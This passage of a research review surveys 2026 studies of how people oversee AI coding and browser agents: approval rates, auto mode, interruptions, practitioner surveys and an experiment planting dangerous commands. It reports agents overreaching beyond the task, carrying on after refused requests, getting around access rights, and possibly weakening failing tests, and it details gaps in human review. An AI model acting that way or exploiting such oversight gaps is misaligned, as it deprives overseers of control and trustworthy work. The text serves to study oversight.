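Two other datasets do cover local agents. Baumann and colleagues collected SWE-chat from developers who had installed Entire, a program that records sessions and links them to the resulting code. Zhu and colleagues recorded their own group's everyday work for TraceLab. The three datasets use "session" differently, so the table counts conversations and the requests within them.

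| | AgentLogs | SWE-chat | TraceLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Almost all Copilot's cloud agent | Eight agents, about 69% of the data from Claude Code | Claude Code and Codex |
| Whose work | Users of popular public repositories | Developers who opted in | 43 developers |
| Conversations | 363,624 | Almost 18,000 | 4,265 |
| Requests | 635,886 | More than 229,000 | About 39,200 |
| Text of prompts and tool calls | Included | Included | Removed |
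| Who wrote each committed line | Not included | Included | Not included |

Only SWE-chat can show how much of the agent's work people kept. The agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions, and people wrote all of it in 25%. About 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%, according to a model that classified their messages. Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

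The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters, and Richards and colleagues argue that the dataset favours successful work because developers have to commit the records. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing because developers had abandoned them, and each of those scored zero. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had published on GitHub, for a total of 20,574 sessions. This sample is broader, but it still depends on what developers chose to make public.

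AgentLogs includes runs that ended in an error or produced a change that nobody merged, but an unmerged change isn't always a failure. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests from Copilot's cloud agent, 20 of them in detail, and found that developers often assigned the same issue several times to explore different solutions. A developer who merges one of three attempts may be satisfied with the agent, even though the other two would look like failures.

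AgentLogs is not a good test of whether an agent's properties determine its controls, because the controls hardly vary. Nearly every session uses the same product, starts in a fresh sandbox and delivers its work as a pull request. Local agents offer more variation, since developers choose how much to approve. The original logs of Claude Code and Codex record the permission mode, so researchers with access to them could compare how the same model behaves with and without a person approving its actions. They would still have to account for developers possibly choosing different modes for different tasks.

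## Usage logs: how much independence users give agents

Companies that sell agents for developers' own machines can see which controls people choose, because their products can record when a user approves an action, interrupts the agent or changes a setting. The fullest account is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with the sample of 998,481 API tool calls. Anthropic timed Claude's turns directly but relied on Claude to judge things like how complex a task was and whether a person took part.

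### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this pattern to users changing how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users auto-approve Claude's actions and step in when something goes wrong.

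The figures also fit other explanations. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the product less or stopped using it. Claude Code also started users in manual approval at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting that setting to their preference. Following the same people from their first session would help separate growing trust from these effects.

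The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret, because a longer turn gives the user more chances to interrupt. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Expertise there means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns also contain about twice as many actions, the rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted does not mean they interrupt more often per action.

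The table shows the most common reasons for stopping, which Claude identified from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
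| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of the interruptions look like safety checks, since most of the listed reasons concern getting the work done. Some corrections and some interruptions for "doing too much" may still have prevented harm. Experienced users' higher interruption rate shows that they are paying attention to progress, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

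Claude also hands control back to users when it asks them questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude can recognise some of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

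Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in SWE-chat, their public dataset, where users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies may define a request for clarification differently. SWE-chat also runs to September 2026, so some of its sessions may have used auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking. The disagreement matters because once a user auto-approves everything, the agent's questions are the main way to return control to the user that doesn't depend on somebody watching.

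### What a 97% approval rate means

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in its earlier engineering post. The company concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex. Anthropic made this argument in support of auto mode, which replaces those prompts.

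The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approve requests because they trust the agent, because they are tired of reviewing, or because the requests are safe. If 1 request in 500 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of requests in the company's illustration. A user who approves 97% is therefore refusing more often than a careful reviewer might need to. The refused 3% still needs to include the dangerous requests, and only a test with known dangerous requests can show whether it does.

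The rise from 93% to 97% is a little more informative, if Anthropic calculated both figures the same way. Users who write rules for routine commands no longer see prompts about them, so the remaining prompts should be harder to approve. Impatient users can also turn prompts off, which leaves the more careful users in the sample. Both changes should lower the approval rate, so something else must have raised it, such as better-judged requests from newer models or less careful reading by users.

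Users behave quite differently when Claude presents a plan for approval. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan raises more questions of preference, such as which feature to build and how, than a request to run a test does, and users may reject a plan simply to ask for a revision.

Anthropic's study of expertise supports this reading. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. People who mainly care about what gets done would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. Plan review still seems a better use of an interruption than command review, because it leads to a change far more often and can catch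 a misunderstanding before Claude acts on it.

Settings give stronger evidence that people want fewer prompts, because somebody has to change them deliberately. Anthropic published three figures.

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Has manually written a rule that allows some Bash commands | 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 |
| Has bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for Bash | 62% of users |
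| Starts with permissions bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the Bash rules are broad. Anthropic reports a figure of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. If both are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that could let a dangerous command through. The share of users with a Bash rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

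The 62% figure is easier to overinterpret than the 25% figure because it includes anyone who has clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command, even a harmless one. The 25% figure describes a more drastic choice, but some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, for which Anthropic recommends the bypass. Judging whether these users were taking a serious risk would require knowing which files, logins and networks their agents could reach. The published figures don't break the sessions down that way, so they can't show whether people bypass permissions less often when an agent can do more damage.

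### A new default

Auto mode has been Claude Code's default on several plans since August 14, so the earlier figures describe use under a different default. New users who let Claude run without manual approval in January had changed a setting to do so, while those who do it now may have just kept the default.

If Anthropic repeated its February study today, the share of sessions without manual approval would probably rise sharply among new users, even if nobody trusted Claude more. A model now handles most approval prompts, so the approval rate would also cover a different set of prompts. People who had chosen another default may have changed it too, because users on some plans get a one-time offer of auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

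Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted it, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because more productive developers may have been more willing to adopt it.

Anthropic could get better evidence from the change of default by comparing people doing similar work who joined just before and just after August 14. Most people in each group would have used whichever mode they were given, so differences in interruptions, corrections and mistakes would reflect the mode more than the kind of person who chooses it.

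### Human involvement in other companies' agents

Anthropic can't directly observe approvals and interruptions in agents that its customers build. Instead, it sampled API calls and used Claude to estimate, from the instructions and conversation before each call, whether a person was taking part. Anthropic reports that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

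Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude, which labelled the calls, sometimes found a person where there was none. When staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved. Many requests contain text written by a person who isn't directing the agent. A moderation agent, for example, may receive a customer's message only to judge it. If one in ten of the calls that Claude labelled as having a human in the loop had none, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%.

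The bound applies only to human involvement that would be visible in the request. Later checks by a customer's staff could make the true amount of human review higher than the estimate, though a check made after an action can't prevent that action.

People appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is troubling if agents with more complex goals need closer supervision. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow more independence. Claude's mistakes in judging human involvement could also explain some of the gap. If simple tasks more often contain a bystander's message, like the one in the moderation example, Claude would overestimate involvement most on those tasks.

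Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The percentage also understates how many tasks include an irreversible step, because it counts calls rather than tasks. If an agent makes 99 reading and editing calls in each task and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible step. Software engineering, which often involves many small edits, accounted for nearly half of all calls.

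Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising code that steals API keys as a normal feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
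| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of those that did, including attempts to steal data, were safety tests and not real attacks. Operators may be keeping riskier agents under closer control, but high scores on both could also be rare if risk and autonomy were unrelated. For example, if 5% of groups were high-risk and an unrelated 20% were highly autonomous, only about 1% would be both. A proper test would compare autonomy across levels of risk for similar work.

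The scores are also rough, because Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. A risk score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading seems low, given how hard cryptocurrency payments are to reverse.

### How much work people hand over

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's logs to measure independence by how much work people delegate. It compares individual Codex users, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI sells Codex, and it employed or paid all the researchers.

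A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent a request estimated to take at least an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

Users can raise both figures just by sending more requests, since each one is another chance to pass the threshold. If everyone had sent 2.8 times as many requests of the same difficulty, that would explain the whole rise in one-hour tasks, but it would have raised the eight-hour share to only about 6%. This calculation simplifies by assuming that all users behave alike, but even so, people seem to have started asking for larger pieces of work. They typically make the big request first, and the opening request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth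 to be for more than an hour of work.

Codex may finish a request for a day's work in minutes, stop to ask a question or need several corrections afterwards, so the size of a request doesn't establish how long Codex works unsupervised. Johnston and colleagues measured running time separately and found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. The measure adds up the hours of agents that run at the same time. Staff at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Gaps of up to 30 minutes count as running time, so the totals may include some time spent waiting for users.

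In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point, which is more work than anyone can watch live. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one at a time. Each additional agent leaves the user less attention for the others, even if the permission settings stay the same.

OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the tools well and get training and advice from coworkers. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, people would use it in much the same way wherever it was available. Their comparison supports the view that the workplace affects how much independence an agent gets, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because OpenAI's staff also do different work from most customers.

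Staufer and colleagues noted that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, doesn't pause for approval once it has started. The choice of task therefore matters more. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Perplexity and Harvard University, covers Comet's use between July and October 2025. The data came from millions of people who used the browser, and a model sorted the requests of 100,000 people who used its agent.

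Yang and colleagues found that productivity and learning together accounted for 57% of requests to the agent, and that 55% of all requests were for personal use. The most common tasks included help with exercises, summaries of research, document editing and product searches. These mostly involve reading or drafting, where mistakes tend to be easier to correct than a wrong purchase. People may be reserving unsupervised use for low-stakes work, or these may be the things they do most often in a browser. The study did not record whether people watched the agent work.

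The average person in the first group to get Comet made nine times as many agent requests as the average person who joined when it opened to everyone in October. But the first group had up to 15 weeks to make those requests and the last group had about three, so some of the gap may be due to the longer period. Over time, requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. That could mean people came to trust Comet with more important work, though a request for help with a course isn't obviously riskier than a flight booking.

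These results describe an early version of Comet, which Perplexity began to replace the day after the study period ended. Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2026 study comparing Perplexity's search product with its more autonomous Computer. On matched tasks, Computer did substantially more of the work for users and finished sooner. Users also attempted a wider range of tasks with it. How much people delegate can depend on the product's design as well as on their trust.

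### Could the agents handle more?

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more independence than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Much of its evidence comes from turn length, which is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

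| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Median Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds |
| Anthropic | 99.9th percentile turn | From under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Median Claude Code turn | About 20 seconds |
| Baumann and colleagues | 99.9th percentile turn | 55 minutes |
| METR | Human time for tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half the time | Nearly 5 hours |

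Baumann and colleagues used public data, so their results offer some independent support for the pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. Turn length measures how long Claude works, while METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, so the difference between them is not strong evidence of an overhang. If Claude finishes a five-hour task in ten minutes, the log contains a ten-minute turn, even though Claude has done the whole task alone. A faster model would shorten the turn further, even if users gave it just as much independence.

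METR also tested models in an idealised setting, with no people to consult and no real consequences. Its estimate is based on a 50% success rate, so someone who needs 95% has good reason to delegate much shorter tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less independence than the models can handle.

Anthropic also argues that if better models alone had made the longest turns longer, their length should have jumped with each new model, but it grew steadily. However, people may need weeks to learn what a new model can do, so better models alone could also produce a fairly smooth curve. The growth also wasn't entirely smooth, since turn length fell after mid-January and, according to the newsletter Latent Space's reading of the same chart, rebounded when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

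The January decline may reflect a change in the mix of users. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give Claude less freedom. Anthropic also suspects that people switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Either change could shorten the longest turns even if users' opinions of Claude stayed the same.

The type of work has also changed. Anthropic's study of expertise found that sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions for deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. A data analysis may simply take longer than a bug fix. Agents also take more actions per prompt for more expert users. Each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with about 9% more actions,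 after controlling for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. That compounds to a difference of roughly 40% between novices and experts, compared with 140% without the controls (five actions versus 12).

Default settings could also explain any gap between what agents can do and how they are used. Until August, new Claude Code users approved actions by hand by default, whether or not they had considered how much they trusted it. If that default prevented useful work, Anthropic's own design caused at least part of the gap.

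Anthropic also cites its employees' sessions, in which Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less and still get better results. But one would also expect this pattern if employees were adjusting their supervision to a more reliable agent, so it isn't evidence that the independence they give Claude lags behind its ability.

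The gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers is better evidence that some people could delegate more, since both groups use the same product. It doesn't show whether the extra work was any good. Baumann and colleagues conclude that autonomy is outpacing oversight, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's conclusion. Users in their data pushed back on Claude's work after nearly half of prompts, regardless of how much of the code it had written. When agents wrote virtually all the code in a commit, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. Those projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's warning isn't proof of an exploitable flaw. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that developers are generally too cautious.

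Each conclusion could be right for different kinds of work. People may supervise harmless tasks too closely and risky ones too loosely, and an average turn length wouldn't show either mistake. To test for an overhang, a company could randomly vary how much approval it requires on comparable tasks, then measure the finished work, corrections and harm. If less approval saved time without more rework or damage, people had been requiring more approval than those tasks needed.

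## Surveys and interviews: how practitioners divide decisions with agents

Usage logs can show that a developer switched off approvals, but not why. Companies that build agents for insurers or banks rarely publish logs. To fill some of this gap, researchers have asked people how they build and supervise agents.

### Short runs in deployed systems

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected data on working agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilots, and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 were about systems in production or pilot use. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields, and about half of the systems served a company's own employees.

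In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent can take at most ten steps before it needs input from its user, and in 47% at most four. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Human review was the most common way of checking quality, at 74%, compared with 52% for using a model as a judge.

Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as teams that depend primarily on human evaluation, but their question let respondents tick every method they used. The human methods included attempts to break the system as well as expert review. The figure therefore means that most teams use people somewhere in their checks, not that a person approves every result. Only 31 respondents answered this question, because every question was optional and this one came in an extra section at the end. The question about steps had 60 answers and counted other software as a possible "user",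 so a few of those short runs may end without any person stepping in.

The interviewed teams said they limit their agents' autonomy on purpose, because they can't yet make them reliable enough to work alone. Ten teams reported using Claude or GPT models that were among the best available at the time, so the limits weren't simply due to weak models. Six teams also gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams confined their agents to sandboxes or simulations. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

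These teams chose the agent's action space and the length of its runs together, based on its reliability. This makes it harder to treat action space as a fixed property that requires certain controls.

When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the data, the number of steps agents were allowed to take rose. They infer that teams cut an agent's autonomy as it approaches deployment. But they didn't follow individual systems over time, so another possible explanation is that agents designed for long runs are less likely to reach deployment.

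### An insurance approval, step by step

One of the 20 teams built an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and get them accepted. The developers set three tasks in a fixed order: look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks. The agent decides how to complete each task, but it can't change the overall objectives.

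A second model then scores its confidence in the result. If the score is low, the system sends the case to an expert. Experts also review a random sample of the high-scoring results, and the rest go through. The users include nurses, who need their own medical knowledge to interpret the agent's output.

Apart from the random sample, the handoff depends entirely on the confidence score, so if the second model is confident about a wrong result, only the sample gives an expert a chance to notice. Without expert review, the team would learn of mistakes much later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

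In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), 95% of participating business users said that a human must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision. Their examples included spending above a set limit and choosing a long-term supplier. This agreement still leaves each company to decide which decisions are critical. The insurance team does so with a confidence threshold, which is based on doubt about the result rather than how much harm a mistake would do.

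### Four forms of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The table shows how the four forms of oversight they found apply to the auth.ts bug fix.

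| Form | What developers do | In the bug fix | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions and write standing instructions | Deny `git push` | They know little about how the agent works |
| Joint planning | Revise a plan with the agent and split up the task | Agree to repair auth.ts and leave the tests alone | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
| Live monitoring | Watch the agent and stop it if necessary | Press Esc when it starts to edit a test | A corrected agent may not get back on track |
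| Later review | Read the changes and run tests | Read the new code before pushing it | The code is unfamiliar, and each fix needs another review |

The interviewers asked what participants did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers divide so neatly.

Participants talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because developers split their work into small tasks. On production software, an agent typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute per task, so there was little to watch. One participant also found that when a run went wrong, it was better to stop it and start again with a rewritten prompt than to steer the agent back.

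Supervision also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes, where a run could last 20 to 25 minutes. The agent can edit files and run commands in both cases, so the difference in supervision has more to do with the consequences of a mistake than with the agent's action space.

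Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, checked this kind of account by observing 19 experienced developers at work. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task of their own and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable assets such as standing instructions. Waiting is separate from monitoring, which fits the earlier finding that developers don't watch throughout a run. However, participants shared their screens and thought aloud, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

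Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to Reddit discussions, where developers described putting most of their effort into planning and handing some of the supervision to other agents. Delegating supervision saves developers attention, but its quality then depends on another model.

### Shortcuts in later review

When developers can't read everything an agent produces, they check something quicker instead. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four of these shortcuts, each of which can fail.

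Some developers trusted the agent to follow its plan, so they reviewed the plan and paid little attention to the agent's intermediate steps. In the bug fix, the plan might be to correct auth.ts, but the agent might also weaken a test that kept failing, and a developer who had read only the plan wouldn't know.

Participants also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said test results are easier to review than code. Several recognised that this works only if the tests are good, and one argued that people must take full responsibility for them. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

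Another shortcut was to skim summaries, explanations or lists of functions for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but probably not a subtle mistake in code that looks normal.

Developers tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked right, but admitted he wasn't a good judge of Go code. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but less useful if they share a model or were trained similarly.

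Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest of these habits, because people check least where they are least able to spot an error. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the speed and complexity of agents rather than laziness. They didn't measure how many errors each shortcut missed, so we can't tell from the interviews which ones are safe enough to keep.

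### What people allow and refuse

Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied permission requests more directly in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey of 115 others. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Type of request or condition | Share |
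|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | The agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | The access has a clear boundary | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | They trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
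| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root or sudo access, which gives wide control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

A request can fall on both sides of this table. Reading a file of passwords, for example, is a read-only action that accesses sensitive data. People seem to consider what an action affects as well as what kind of action it is. Deletion made most respondents more cautious, but far fewer ruled it out. One interviewee relied on backups and git to recover from mistakes.

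A developer's firm limit on sensitive data works only if the agent has to ask permission before accessing it. Claude Code normally takes read-only actions without a prompt, so a developer who would refuse to let an agent read a credentials file may never be asked.

Some interviewees had also given permission for more than they intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It overreached by changing others too, though it stayed within its permissions. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could tell an agent "do not attempt anything that needs my password" instead of only refusing it access to one password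 file.

### What changes how closely people look

Respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues paid more attention to requests that could do more damage. 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Once an agent was working, 70.1% supervised it more closely if the task was important or risky. These answers support the theory that an agent's action space and environment should affect its supervision.

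Other influences on supervision had little to do with the agent. About a third of respondents (33.6%) had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, he would read nothing, test the result and release it. The same agent could therefore get much less supervision when time is short.

Reliability also affected supervision, with 31.8% of respondents reducing their supervision after an agent had performed well several times. This is informal graduated autonomy, so it can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is.

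Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between the kinds of work a developer did. This is compatible with the results on risky requests, because two developers may both check a deletion more closely than a file read even if one of them checks far more overall.

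The survey also found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss actions such as reading a secret key or deleting a database, because they may leave no trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Knowing about the risks may not make people more careful, or heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests by habit. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

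Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that have clear limits, make their actions visible or let users undo mistakes, so better reliability alone may not be enough.

The pilot questionnaire used the five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. Participants found the roles slow and hard to interpret, so the final survey used a simpler scale from close supervision to independent work. The roles may still suit experts who rate products, but the pilot, which involved only three people, suggests that they work less well for users describing their own habits.

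### How far to trust the answers

People may describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. While 73.0% of respondents claimed to understand their agent's behaviour fully, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The questions and samples differed, but interviewers can also ask people to explain what they claim to understand, which isn't possible with a tick-box. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people had become less careful than the 33.6% who admitted it. Logged approval rates can't correct these answers because they don't show whether people read the requests they approved.

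The samples are also unrepresentative. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events about agents, and their main results exclude systems that never reached a pilot. Teams with successful agents may have been more willing to talk. Dhanorkar and colleagues sought heavy users in well-resourced companies. Salerno and colleagues recruited through contacts, social media and Reddit, which may attract people with strong opinions about permissions. Their study also lacked the background data to compare answers by tool, seniority or company size.

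Getting survey answers from real people has become difficult. Wu and colleagues offered six dollars for each valid response and received 583 submissions, but kept only 203. They rejected 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and another submitted an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The researchers kept 79 of 91 responses from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, but only 124 of 492 from social media and referrals.

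### Ten steps and many minutes

Deployed agents that stop within ten steps and coding agents that run longer can both be typical, partly because steps, tool calls and minutes measure different things. GitHub's cloud agents average about 46 tool calls per session, and the longest Claude Code turns last more than 45 minutes.

Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent could take before it needed input, whereas logs record how many it actually took. The traces from Zhu and colleagues show that most coding requests are short too, and a long session can consist of many short exchanges. A run with few steps can still take a long time. Two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so an agent with a ten-step limit may work for longer than a coding agent in a typical turn.

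The limits still differ, since a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control. The effort needed to check the work helps explain this difference.

| | Insurance approval | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Mostly the team that builds the agent | Mostly the developer who uses it |
| Quickest useful check | An expert reviews the result | The agent runs automated tests |
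| Feedback without that check | Financial losses or delayed approvals | A fault that may appear only in use |
| When researchers collected the data | April to November 2025 | Mid-2025 to September 2026 |

A coding agent can test its own edits, so it can take more steps before it needs help, but this also encourages the shortcut of trusting passing tests. The insurance agent has no equivalent test for whether a treatment is medically necessary, and errors can build up over many steps, so its developers have good reason to bring in an expert early.

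The case studies by Pan and colleagues support this explanation, because they include software as well as business tasks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely. It moved code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system. It worked in a sandbox that mirrored the real system, and its changes had to pass automated checks before they went into use. The researchers identify coding as one of the few fields where such checks are available. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that whether the work can be checked matters more than whether the customer is a large company.

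The stakes matter within software too. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who were working in the same period, also kept production tasks short but let prototypes run longer. Some of the apparent contrast between enterprise and coding agents may therefore reflect the difference between production work and experiments.

The age of the data may account for more of the gap. Wu and colleagues report that 31% of developers used AI agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Companies may have raised their step limits over the same period, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their own percentages as fixed estimates. A more reliable model would also justify longer runs in insurance. But feedback on an approval wouldn't arrive any sooner, so the team would still need its experts to find out whether the model had improved.

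## Experiments: how well people and automated reviewers catch harmful actions

Several studies in 2026 planted requests known to be harmful and recorded who stopped them, to measure how many dangerous requests people catch. The results for people varied widely between studies.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic used this method to compare people with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

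The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them stopped, so the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
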